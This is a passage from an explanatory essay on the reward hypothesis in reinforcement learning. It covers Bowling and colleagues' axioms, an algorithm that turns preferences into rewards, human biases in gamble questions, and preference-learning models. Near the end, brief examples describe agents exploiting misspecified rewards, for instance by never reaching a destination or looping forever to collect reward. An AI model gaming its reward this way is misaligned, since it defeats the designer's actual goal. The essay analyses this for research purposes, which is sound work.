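because r(t) and γ(t) are the same for every history that follows t. The same holds for B, so u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t) and therefore equal each other. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + γ(t) shows that the two gambles in the axiom have equal expected utility.

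Bowling and colleagues also use the theorem as the basis for an algorithm that constructs the reward from comparisons between lotteries.

### What the preferences determine

If Alice's preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine everything about the reward except its unit. She can double every reward, but she can't add 1 to each of them, because that would favour longer histories over shorter ones. She can't freely use reward shaping either, because although the added rewards cancel over an unending run, they can change comparisons between finite histories that end in different states.

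The preferences also determine the discount. For any lotteries A and B that Alice does not consider equally good, γ(t) is the difference in utility between t·A and t·B, divided by the difference in utility between A and B. The discount is arbitrary only if she is indifferent between all lotteries. Changing the discount to make learning easier would therefore change the goal.

The axioms allow different transitions to have different discounts, so the discount might be 0.9 for ordinary moves and 0 for the move that ends a game. Bowling and colleagues don't specifically address hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount from one step to the next depends on how far away the steps are.

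A reward function with a single fixed discount can fail to represent even preferences that seem reasonable. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever. It can take a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The paper also assigns utilities to four routes that combine the paths. No reward function with a fixed discount below 1 matches all seven utilities. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the four combined routes give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

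Pitis proves that a fixed discount can still reproduce the utility of the best policy. For any discount below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility, from every state, both to following the optimal policy and to taking any first action and then following it. However, this reward may rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, so it would not meet Bowling and colleagues' standard.

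### Where temporal indifference comes from

The idea that a shared beginning shouldn't affect a comparison comes from economics. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) credits Tjalling Koopmans with a version of it for streams of rewards. Delaying two streams by one period and starting both with the same reward should not change their ranking.

Pitis adapted this kind of reasoning to reinforcement learning by adding three axioms to the four classical ones. Two policies that produce identical behaviour must be equally good, the agent must keep the same ranking of plans after taking an action, and what happens in the very distant future must eventually stop mattering. Together, the axioms yield a reward and a discount for each state-action pair. The discount may exceed 1 on some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

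Pitis ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy. A risk that the agent took without harm can be missing from a completed history, whereas a policy includes every possible outcome. Pitis acknowledges that people would find it difficult to state preferences between such abstract objects. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by using lotteries over histories, which include the bad outcomes and their probabilities.

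Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, also rank lotteries over finite histories, and they need only one axiom beyond the classical four. Their memorylessness axiom requires that Alice prefer t·A to t·B exactly when she prefers A to B. The utility of A and the utility of t·A must then rank lotteries in the same way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that two such utility functions can differ only in their zero point and unit. The change in the zero point is the reward for t, and the change in the unit is a multiplier on everything that follows:

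u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

Memorylessness lets the multiplier m(t) be any positive number, so it allows the card that doubles later points. To get a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity, which makes every multiplier equal to 1. Under additivity, earlier events affect neither the order nor the strength of preferences about the future. They note that a designer can still imitate a constant discount by giving the process a chance of ending after each step.

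Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is the special case of temporal indifference in which every discount is 1. They also state that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal indifference if the discount can be any number that is 0 or more, but their proof assumes a discount above 0, and the equivalence fails at 0. For example, after a game ends, Alice is indifferent between futures that she would otherwise rank, which memorylessness forbids. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, allow for this by adding an exception for terminal events, and also give a version of temporal indifference in which every event has the same discount. The table compares these conditions when the four classical axioms also hold.

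| Condition | Effect of a step on preferences between later events | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Leaves their order and strength unchanged | 1 |
| Memorylessness, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Leaves their order unchanged | Any number above 0 |
| Memorylessness with terminal events, Shakerinava and colleagues | Leaves their order unchanged or makes them irrelevant | Any number from 0 upwards |
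| Temporal indifference, Bowling and colleagues | Same, but never makes them stronger | From 0 to 1 |
| Temporal indifference with a fixed discount, Shakerinava and colleagues | Weakens all of them by the same factor | One number from 0 to 1 |

Consistency doesn't require the upper limit of 1. The economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier derived the limit by assuming that utilities are bounded. If a step had a multiplier above 1, repeating it before a history with non-zero utility would eventually push the utility past any bound. Pitis replies that some steps can't be repeated, such as a chess player's opening pawn move. Bowling and colleagues allow any sequence of transitions, but they don't require utilities to be bounded. A reward of 1 per step with a discount of 1 already produces unbounded utilities. They could therefore drop the upper limit without contradiction.

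*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts all five axioms to preferences between distributions of returns. It uses a fixed discount, which may equal 1 but not 0.

### Assumptions outside the axioms

The theorem concerns lotteries over finite histories, but a designer usually wants to compare policies that may run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore count one policy as at least as good as another if, for every sufficiently large n, its lottery over histories of length n is at least as good. The expected utility of that lottery is the policy's value over n steps, so a reward that ranks lotteries correctly also ranks policies correctly.

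This rule covers several common objectives. Without discounting, for example, a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually has a higher total too. But the rule can leave policies unranked, even though Alice can compare every pair of lotteries. Suppose one robot earns 1 on the first day and 2 on every later odd-numbered day, while another earns 2 on every even-numbered day. Their totals are 1 and 0 after one day, 1 and 2 after two, and 3 and 2 after three. The lead changes every day, so neither robot's total ever stays at least as high as the other's.

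Abel and Ho call the rule natural but "just one choice". Pitis's alternative, an axiom about the distant future, excludes undiscounted cases like this one.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that, given their assumptions, the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if preferences satisfy the five axioms. The axioms are sufficient, but they are necessary only for reproducing preferences between all lotteries, not for ranking policies. Suppose Alice's preferences satisfy every axiom, and she then reverses her ranking of histories that last a single step. Her new preferences will usually violate temporal indifference. But her ranking of policies depends only on what happens from some point onwards, so it stays the same and the original reward still represents it.

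Those lotteries can include histories that are impossible in the environment. Bowling and colleagues define goals before specifying an environment, so their axioms apply to every sequence of transitions, including two evening shifts in a row for a robot that always alternates shifts. If a designer cares about only one environment, their preferences could violate the axioms on impossible histories and still have a suitable reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's axioms are less demanding because they apply only to transitions that fit together.

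Another assumption concerns whose goal it is. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if it belongs to the agent, which can then calculate the reward from its own observations and actions, and objective if it belongs to a designer with a separate stream of observations. For example, Alice might have a camera that shows whether the parcel is broken, while the robot can't tell. The theorem still applies, but the reward is Markov with respect to what Alice observes, so the robot may receive different rewards for the same observation and action.

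For objective goals, Bowling and colleagues have Alice apply the discounts before sending the rewards, though she could send each reward and discount separately. The robot then only has to add up the numbers it receives. If the discount is 0.9 on every step and the third reward is 1, she sends 0.81. She therefore has to track the product of all discounts so far, even though her reward function needs only the latest observation.

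### Has the theorem settled the reward hypothesis?

The theorem answers a precise mathematical question, but it doesn't establish whether every goal satisfies the axioms. That depends partly on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the reward hypothesis is true if a goal is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive almost the same equation from memorylessness and the classical axioms, although memorylessness involves neither a discount nor strength of preference. Their result is a good reply to a sceptic, who could also argue that temporal indifference is little more than the desired equation rewritten in terms of gambles, because the proof takes only a few lines of algebra and the discount already appears in the axiom. The main substantive requirement is therefore that the past must not reverse the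 order of two futures, which Alice can check without knowing anything about rewards.

I think the theorem is best understood as restating the reward hypothesis as a testable condition on goals.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that writing down a Markov reward commits the designer to all five axioms, whether or not they suit the goal. Suppose Alice gives a reward of 1 for an on-time parcel, 0 for a late one and −5 for a broken one, and each delivery ends the run. She has then made a guaranteed late delivery exactly as good as a gamble with a five in six chance of an on-time parcel and a one in six chance of a broken one, even if she never meant to accept that trade.

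## How does the algorithm turn preferences into numbers?

If Alice's preferences satisfy the five axioms, an algorithm that Bowling and colleagues give in an appendix can work out the reward and the discount for every transition. Alice only has to compare lotteries over histories of at most two transitions, and she doesn't need to know how the environment behaves.

### Why two transitions are enough

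The algorithm relies on the theorem's equation, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), in which r(t) is simply u(t). If h is t itself, the equation becomes u(t·t) = u(t) + γ(t)u(t). Dividing by u(t) and rearranging gives the discount:

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

The remaining task is to measure these utilities, which takes most of the work:

1. List the empty history, every single transition t and every doubled transition t·t.
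2. Sort the list from worst to best.
3. For each history on the list, find the probability p that makes Alice indifferent between that history and a gamble. The gamble gives the worst history on the list with probability p and the best one otherwise.
4. Subtract each history's p from the p of the empty history. The result is the history's utility.
5. Set r(t) to u(t), and calculate γ(t) from the formula above.

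The probability p, or the weight on the worst history, measures how far a history falls below the best one, as a share of the distance between best and worst. The subtraction in step 4 sets the utility of the empty history to 0, as the theorem requires, and the distance from worst to best to 1.

### A robot that serves drinks

Suppose a robot serves drinks, and only three transitions are possible: delivering a drink, spilling one or waiting. Alice's preferences correspond to a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.5 for delivering, a reward of −4 and a discount of 0.5 for spilling, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9 for waiting. She has never written these numbers down, but they determine how she compares lotteries.

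Delivering twice has a utility of 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and spilling twice has a utility of −4 + 0.5 × (−4) = −6. These are the best and worst histories on the list, and they are 9 units apart. One delivery is 1 unit below the best, so its weight is 1/9.

| History | Alice's utility | Weight on the worst history | Utility from step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver twice | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Deliver | 2 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
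| Nothing, wait, or wait twice | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Spill | −4 | 7/9 | −4/9 |
| Spill twice | −6 | 1 | −2/3 |

The algorithm returns a reward of 2/9 for delivering, −4/9 for spilling and 0 for waiting. These are Alice's rewards divided by 9, and since the unit is arbitrary, they represent the same goal. The formula gives the correct discount for both delivering, (1/3)/(2/9) − 1 = 0.5, and spilling, (−2/3)/(−4/9) − 1 = 0.5. For waiting, it requires dividing 0 by 0.

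### Searching for the weights

The most direct way to find a weight is to ask Alice for it. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, a 2012 paper on measuring users' preferences, calls this a standard gamble query and says it is practically impossible to answer with confidence. Alice can more easily say whether a particular gamble is better or worse than a guaranteed outcome, and a series of such answers can narrow down a utility to any required precision.

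Bisection chooses the gambles efficiently, because each answer halves the range of possible weights. To find the weight for one delivery, the algorithm first asks Alice to compare a certain delivery with a gamble that has an even chance of two spills or two deliveries. She prefers the certain delivery, so the weight is below 1/2. She still prefers the delivery when the chance of two spills falls to 1/4 and then to 1/8, but at 1/16 she prefers the gamble. Three more answers place the weight between 14/128 and 15/128. The midpoint of that range, 0.113, is close to the true weight of 0.111.

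If Alice answers seven questions like this for each history between the best and the worst, the algorithm gives rewards of 0.219 for delivering and −0.445 for spilling. The discounts are 0.52 and 0.50.

Bowling and colleagues describe their search as binary, but the rule in their pseudocode doesn't work. The weight starts at 1, so the gamble is certain to produce the worst history. If Alice prefers the other history to this gamble, the rule multiplies the weight by 3/2, giving 1.5, which isn't a probability. The rule also changes the weight in the wrong direction, since the gamble needs a smaller weight on the worst history to match the one Alice prefers.

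Swapping the two directions wouldn't be enough to fix the rule. The search for the weight of one spill, which is 7/9, would then go from 1 to 1/2, 3/4 and 9/8, which is again above 1. The changes must get smaller as the search proceeds, as they do in bisection. The version of the paper dated 3 December 2026 still contains the faulty rule, although it links to a Python implementation. The error affects only the search, not the theorem or the formulas for the reward and discount.

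The printed sorting procedure also has a fault. It splits the list into histories at least as good as a chosen one and histories that are worse, then sorts each part the same way. Because the chosen history stays in the first part, a list of two histories already in order never gets shorter, and the procedure runs forever. Merge sort, the standard method Bowling and colleagues name in their text, doesn't have this problem.

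### Transitions with no reward

More precise answers can't reveal the discount for waiting. Waiting twice has a utility of 0 whatever the discount is, because the discount only multiplies a reward of 0. Two robots could therefore have very different discounts for waiting and still produce the same table. This gap is serious because many ordinary transitions have no reward of their own and matter only by delaying or preventing something else.

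The theorem's equation provides a repair. Instead of following t with itself, Alice can follow it with any reference history h that has a non-zero utility. Rearranging the equation gives

γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h)

Suppose h is one spill. Waiting and then spilling has a utility of 0 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, so the discount for waiting is (−3.6 − 0)/(−4) = 0.9. If the axioms hold, some single transition can serve as h unless Alice is indifferent between all histories. In that case, the discount doesn't matter.

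The repair does not have to lengthen the list, because each t·h can replace t·t. Alice has to add the new histories before she identifies the best and worst, since one of them might lie outside the old range. The printed algorithm also calculates a discount for the empty history, which is another division of 0 by 0, but that calculation can be left out.

A reference history also helps when some doubled transitions are impossible. The robot that alternates between morning and evening shifts never has two mornings in a row, but the original formula requires Alice to evaluate that sequence. The repaired formula lets her follow a morning with an evening instead.

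### How errors affect the discount

The discount is calculated from a ratio of measured utilities, so small errors can change it a lot. On the scale from step 4, one delivery has a utility of 0.222 and two have a utility of 0.333, so the true discount for delivering is 0.5. If the first utility is measured 0.01 too high and the second 0.01 too low, the calculated discount is 0.323/0.232 − 1 = 0.39. If both errors go the other way, it is 0.343/0.212 − 1 = 0.62.

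Smaller rewards make this worse. For a transition with a utility of 0.02 and a discount of 0.5, the same errors could put the calculated discount anywhere between −0.33 and 3. The original formula is therefore undefined for a reward of 0 and unreliable for rewards near 0.

A reference history with a large utility, positive or negative, reduces the error. If every transition on the list is followed by a spill instead of a repeat of itself, the scale runs from two spills to one delivery, which is 8 of Alice's units, and a spill has a utility of −0.5. With errors of 0.01 in each utility, the discount for delivering now falls between 0.45 and 0.55.

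Even this may not be precise enough if the discount is close to 1. A reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 100 with a discount of 0.99, but only 50 with a discount of 0.98. To measure a discount of 0.99 to within 0.001, using the spill as the reference, Alice would need to answer about 13 questions for each history instead of seven.

Extreme outcomes cause a similar problem by stretching the scale. Suppose the robot could also injure a guest. Alice gives this a utility of −1,000, and nothing that happens afterwards matters to her. The distance from worst to best is now 1,003 units, so the difference between delivering a drink and doing nothing is only 0.002 of the scale. Seven questions locate a weight only to within 1/128, or about 0.008, so both histories would probably get the same utility. Measuring the utility of a delivery to within 1% would take about 16 questions.

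### How many questions Alice must answer

With 1,000 observations and 10 actions, there are 10,000 possible transitions and about 20,000 histories on the list. If each history needs seven lottery questions for a precision of 0.01, Alice has to answer about 140,000 questions. At ten seconds each, that would take nearly 390 hours.

Sorting the list takes about 267,000 simpler comparisons between two histories. Most of these are unnecessary, because the search for the weights uses only the best and worst histories. Alice can find those two with about 30,000 comparisons, and the weights then determine the order of the rest.

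Bowling and colleagues describe the algorithm as efficient because its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions. Their estimate treats the required precision as fixed. Each additional question about a history halves the error, so greater precision takes fairly few extra questions for any one history, but the total number of questions still grows in proportion to the number of histories on the list. The number of transitions can also be enormous, since twenty yes-or-no sensors give more than a million possible observations.

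The algorithm needs little information in small worlds. A world with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 transitions if the agent observes the state, which gives 81 histories and at most 553 lottery questions at the same precision. Alice's answers are enough to compare all of that world's more than one million deterministic policies, but only because the axioms extend her preferences from short histories to long ones.

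Choosing the questions more carefully can sometimes reduce their number. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) compares several ways of choosing lottery questions. With one of the older methods, the first 21 answers did not improve the upper estimate of the utility function. The new method approached the true function faster than the others. In that setting the outcomes are numbers, so an answer about one outcome can also limit the possible utilities of others. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm treats each transition as a separate unknown, so learning the reward for spilling doesn't help determine the reward for waiting.

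### Goals that violate the axioms

Bowling and colleagues present the algorithm for a preference relation that is "known to satisfy" the five axioms. The algorithm doesn't check this, so if the preferences violate the axioms, it can return a reward for a different goal without warning.

Suppose a guest wants exactly one drink, so Alice gives both one delivery and two deliveries a utility of 2. The algorithm calculates a discount of 2/2 − 1 = 0 for delivering, so nothing after the first delivery counts. A robot trained on this result would have no reason to avoid spilling drinks after its first delivery, even though Alice still cares about those spills.

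The result is even less useful when the goal is to do a different job on each shift. In the earlier example, only a day with two different jobs had a utility above 0. The list contains single shifts and doubled shifts, but no morning of cleaning followed by an evening of inspecting. Every history on the list therefore has a utility of 0, so the algorithm gives every transition a reward of 0 and can't calculate any of the discounts.

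Adding all the other histories of two transitions wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose Alice's preferences match the table for the drinks robot, except that a third drink would make the guest ill, so she gives three deliveries in a row a utility of −10. The original reward and discount give those deliveries a utility of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The two goals agree on every history of up to two transitions, so the algorithm returns the same reward for both, and a robot trained on it would serve the third drink.

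### Can questions establish that the axioms hold?

A few more questions can easily reveal some violations. Alice could calculate each discount with two different reference histories and check whether the results agree. For the guest who wants one drink, following a delivery with another delivery gives a discount of 0, while following it with a spill gives (−2 − 2)/(−4) = 1. Temporal indifference allows only one discount per transition, and the difference is too large to be a measurement error, so her preferences must violate the axiom.

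Alice could also test the reward after constructing it. As *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains, a reward and a discount together rank all distributions over trajectories with the same starting conditions, so she can compare this ranking with her own preferences between some longer histories. Comparing histories with three deliveries would reveal the problem with the third drink.

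A violation may also appear only across several answers together. The economics paper *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives a small set of choices between streams of outcomes that no stationary preference (one that meets Koopmans's condition on shared delays) could produce.

However, no finite number of answers can prove that all five axioms hold. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) points out that completeness and transitivity are universal statements, so a single counterexample refutes them. But there are infinitely many lotteries, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove them. Continuity can't even be refuted this way, because if Alice rejects a gamble with a one in a thousand chance of disaster, she might still accept one with a one in a million chance.

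The same limit applies even if Alice is certain to satisfy the four classical axioms and only temporal indifference is in doubt. Suppose a procedure uses her answers to questions about histories of at most N transitions, where N is at least 2, and reports that her preferences satisfy temporal indifference. If the utility of a single history with N + 1 transitions changes, her answers stay the same, so the procedure must return the same result. But under the axioms, the utilities of shorter histories determine the utility of this one, so the change violates temporal indifference and the result is wrong.

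Even a procedure that chooses its questions as it goes along can't verify that Alice's preferences satisfy the axioms. If it stops after finitely many questions, it has only asked about histories up to some length, and her preferences could violate the axioms on longer ones.

Bounded questions could be enough if Alice knew in advance that her goal needs only limited memory. A weighted automaton keeps a fixed number of running quantities, updates them by linear rules after each input symbol, and combines them into a single number at the end. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (2020) shows that if two automata with n₁ and n₂ states (one per running quantity) ever give different results, they do so on some input of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols.

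A discounted sum of Markov rewards can be calculated by tracking only two quantities, the total so far and the product of the discounts so far. If an automaton with n states can calculate Alice's utility, it's therefore enough to check that the sum equals her utility on every history of up to n + 1 transitions. With n = 3 and 40 possible transitions, there are 2,560,000 histories of length four alone. Alice would also need to know her utilities exactly. Her answers can't establish that n states are enough, so she would need another reason to believe it.

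The linear program can report failure because Alice supplies the whole goal as a finite list for one known environment. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm covers preferences over infinitely many histories, but it relies on the axioms for everything it doesn't measure. The table compares the two algorithms.

| | Linear program, Abel and colleagues | Algorithm from preferences, Bowling and colleagues |
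|---|---|---|
| Input | A list of acceptable policies, the transition probabilities, the discount and the starting state | The possible transitions and Alice's comparisons between lotteries over short histories |
| Output | A reward for each state-action pair, or a report that none exists | An approximate reward and discount for each transition |
| Cost | Polynomial in the size of the environment and the list, though the list can be exponentially long | About two histories per transition, with about seven lottery questions each for a precision of 0.01, plus sorting |
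| Impossible goals | Reports that no reward exists | May return a reward for a different goal, or fail to calculate a discount |

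## Can people or AI judges supply the comparisons?

Bowling and colleagues' algorithm needs someone who can compare gambles and whose answers reflect the goal. Asking Alice only to rank histories would be easier, but rankings often contain too little information.

### Why rankings are not enough

Knowing that Alice prefers A to B and B to C doesn't tell us whether she would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the best action depends on the answer. An agent can act safely for a reward of 0, or take a risk with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risk is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should take the risk in the first case and play safe in the second. The three outcomes rank in the same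 order in both cases, so comparing them can't reveal which case is the right one.

Longer histories sometimes provide the missing comparison. If the agent could win once and lose once in the same run, comparing that run with two safe steps would show whether a win outweighs a loss. In this example nothing happens after the first action, so Alice can't make that comparison.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the information a ranking gives about the reward depends on the environment. In some environments, a complete and error-free ranking of partial runs determines the reward except for its scale. In others, it determines only the order of the rewards for single transitions and which of those rewards are zero.

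### What each kind of feedback determines

Skalse and colleagues give similar results for other kinds of feedback. They assume unlimited data, a fixed environment and a known discount factor. The table leaves out transitions the agent can't make or never reaches.

| Feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A demonstrator who takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
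| A demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often, by a known formula | Reward shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of an action that keep its average the same |
| Error-free rankings of partial runs | At least the unit, and in some environments much more |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete runs | The unit, and shaping that gives every starting state the same score |
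| Comparisons of partial runs, with errors that follow a known formula | Nothing |

Lotteries leave some shaping open here because complete runs never end. Bowling and colleagues rule it out by including histories that stop early.

In the last row, errors make the feedback more informative, which seems paradoxical. A judge who never errs picks the better history every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. If a judge errs more often when two histories are close, the error rate shows how far apart they are.

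Many of these gaps don't matter to a designer who only needs the best policy for the same environment. The gap left by error-free rankings does matter, as the example of the risky action shows.

### How people answer gamble questions

Health economists have long valued illnesses using standard gambles, the kind of question that Bowling and colleagues' algorithm requires. A person chooses between living with an illness and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. The chance of success at which the person has no preference between the two is the utility of the illness, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health.

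Ock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, put such questions to 407 members of the South Korean public. Each person valued five of eight descriptions of liver disease, which the researchers had sorted into three levels of severity. Of the 407 people, 125 (31%) gave a more severe illness a higher utility than a milder one. Fewer of them, 84 (21%), made this mistake when rating illnesses from 0 to 100. The comparison slightly favours the rating scale, because each person rated only four illnesses and so had fewer chances to be inconsistent.

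Among the people whose standard gamble answers were consistent, average utilities ranged from 0.40 for liver cancer needing palliative care to 0.85 for the mildest conditions. Among those whose answers were inconsistent, every average was between 0.50 and 0.57. The questions started with a fifty-fifty gamble, so some of these people may have stayed near the starting point because they didn't understand the task.

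The standard gamble also produces a systematic bias, which would remain even if random mistakes like these averaged out. *QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) used answers from 97 students to compare the standard gamble with a method that involves no risk, which asks how many years in full health would be as good as 20 years of illness. The two methods should agree if people maximise expected utility and value each year of life equally.

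| Illness | Standard gamble | Trading years | Standard gamble, corrected | Trading years, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Middle | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Most severe | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The corrections come from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give extra weight to losses, and overweight small probabilities while underweighting large ones. Lipman and colleagues measured these tendencies in each student and calculated what utilities, given them, would produce the student's answers. The median student gave losses twice the weight of gains. After correction, the differences between the two methods were no longer statistically significant.

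This supports prospect theory's explanation, but it doesn't establish that the corrected numbers are true. The correction assumes that people treat the illness as their reference point. A version of it that fitted standard curves to the students' answers left clear differences between the methods. Also, 29 of the 97 students gave at least one illness a lower value than another that was at least as bad in every respect.

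There is more evidence that people violate the independence axiom than that they violate transitivity. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) had people repeat choices between gambles to separate lasting preferences from mistakes. Few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and the data were compatible with everyone having transitive preferences. For independence, Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, note that many experiments have found violations that suggest a special preference for certainty, although recent studies question how common the effect is. Such a preference would be a particular problem for Bowling and colleagues' algorithm, because every question in its search compares a guaranteed history with a gamble.

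### Are the goals rational even if the answers are not?

Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. People may choose badly and still have goals that they could state rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, which concerns preferences that satisfy the axioms, however anyone discovers them. It doesn't protect the algorithm, because the algorithm relies entirely on Alice's answers, and answering a question is also behaviour.

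The drinks robot example shows how much damage a bias can do. Alice's true rewards are 2 for a delivery and −4 for a spill, both with a discount of 0.5. Suppose she gives losses twice the weight of gains, like the median student, and treats the guaranteed history in each question as her reference point. She then demands a higher chance of the best outcome than her goal requires before she will give up the guaranteed history.

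| Guaranteed history | Chance of the best outcome that matches her goal | Chance she asks for |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One spill | 0.22 | 0.36 |

From these answers, the algorithm calculates that a spill is 3.1 times as bad as a delivery is good, instead of twice as bad. It also calculates discounts of 0.42 for delivering and 0.83 for spilling. More questions wouldn't help, because Alice would answer them with the same bias.

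A consistency check would reveal a problem, because the calculated discount for delivering is 0.42 if Alice follows a delivery with another delivery but 0.32 if she follows it with a spill. But the check can't show whether her goal violates the axioms or her answers misreport a goal that satisfies them. She could correct her answers as Lipman and colleagues did, but only by assuming that the extra weight on losses is a mistake. If she still endorses that weight after reflection, the correction would remove part of her goal.

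Lipman and colleagues decline to call loss aversion irrational. Someone has to decide whether it is before the algorithm can use the answers, and the answers alone don't provide enough information to decide.

### Replacing exact answers with a noise model

Researchers who learn rewards from human feedback rarely ask for exact points of indifference. They usually show people two short segments of behaviour, ask which is better, and assume that the answers contain random errors. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If G(A) and G(B) are the total rewards of two segments, the probability that a person prefers A is

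P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(G(B) − G(A)))

If segments A and B have equal total rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's total is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it's higher by 2, its chance is 88%. The learning algorithm searches for the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. It therefore still works when a few answers contradict each other, and it can estimate how strong preferences are without asking anyone to judge a lottery.

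Those strengths depend entirely on the assumed error formula. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of error wouldn't reveal them, and that real data are unlikely to fit the assumptions perfectly. For example, if people make mistakes because two videos look alike, the model will treat those mistakes as evidence that the videos have similar rewards.

Even when the formula is right, the necessary data may be impractical to collect. In the risky-action example, people would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were 9. Distinguishing the two prizes this way would require asking people the same question, with an obvious answer, many thousands of times.

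The choice of segments matters too. Researchers usually compare segments of equal length, so adding the same constant to every reward changes both totals equally and doesn't affect the predicted answers, but it can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues describe a task with a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches its destination. Adding 2 makes each step worth 1, so the agent does best by never arriving. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing comparisons between segments of different lengths, as Bowling and colleagues do when they include the empty history. Segments of a single transition also provide no information about the discount.

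A learned reward must also generalise to situations that nobody compared. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, observe that each comparison supplies at most one bit of information and doesn't show why the person made the choice. If a person always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box instead of a small blue one, the learned reward may favour red boxes even if the person cares only about size. They therefore collect a short reason with each answer, such as "because it picks up the large box". This made the learned rewards up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods when the misleading pattern changed.

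### When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

Researchers who use the Bradley–Terry model often assume that people judge a segment by the reward collected within it. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions, and they measure that quality by regret, the expected reward an agent gives up by not taking the best action.

Suppose an agent starts five steps from its destination and receives a reward of −1 for each step. One segment shows it taking two steps closer, and another shows it taking two steps further away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The agent then has three steps left in the first case and seven in the second, which brings its total reward for the trip to −5 or −9. The best possible total is −5, so the regrets are 0 and 4. If regret replaces reward in the formula, the probability of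 preferring the first segment is 98%.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with people recruited online. They taught participants to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each type of road had its own cost. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

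The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person actually gave. The advantage is modest, and even the regret model left most of the variation unexplained. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with large samples of answers, but the regret model did so more often with small samples.

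Regret also helps with the problem of the risky action. Someone who judges by regret prefers taking the risk to playing safe when the prize is 11, even in a run where the agent lost, and prefers playing safe when the prize is 9. The answers distinguish the two cases because the person judges the whole gamble and not just its result. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always determine which policies are optimal, even when the answers contain no errors and the discount is unknown.

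However, the judge must be able to recognise the best action, and designers often use reinforcement learning because they don't know which action is best. Regret, unlike the preferences Bowling and colleagues consider, also depends on what else the agent could have done, so the same history can reflect good choices in one environment and bad ones in another.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns a "reward" of 0 for every optimal action and a negative number for every other action. In the original environment, this is a shaped version of the true reward, so if it is learned exactly, it preserves the ranking of policies from a given start. But equal-length comparisons can't determine whether a constant has been added to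 the reward at every step. In the example with the destination, stepping away and back has a regret of 2. If the learned numbers are too high by more than 1 per step, the agent gains reward by repeating this forever.

### Checking a reward against a person's rankings

Another approach is to write the reward by hand and use people's comparisons to test it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces the trajectory alignment coefficient, which is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

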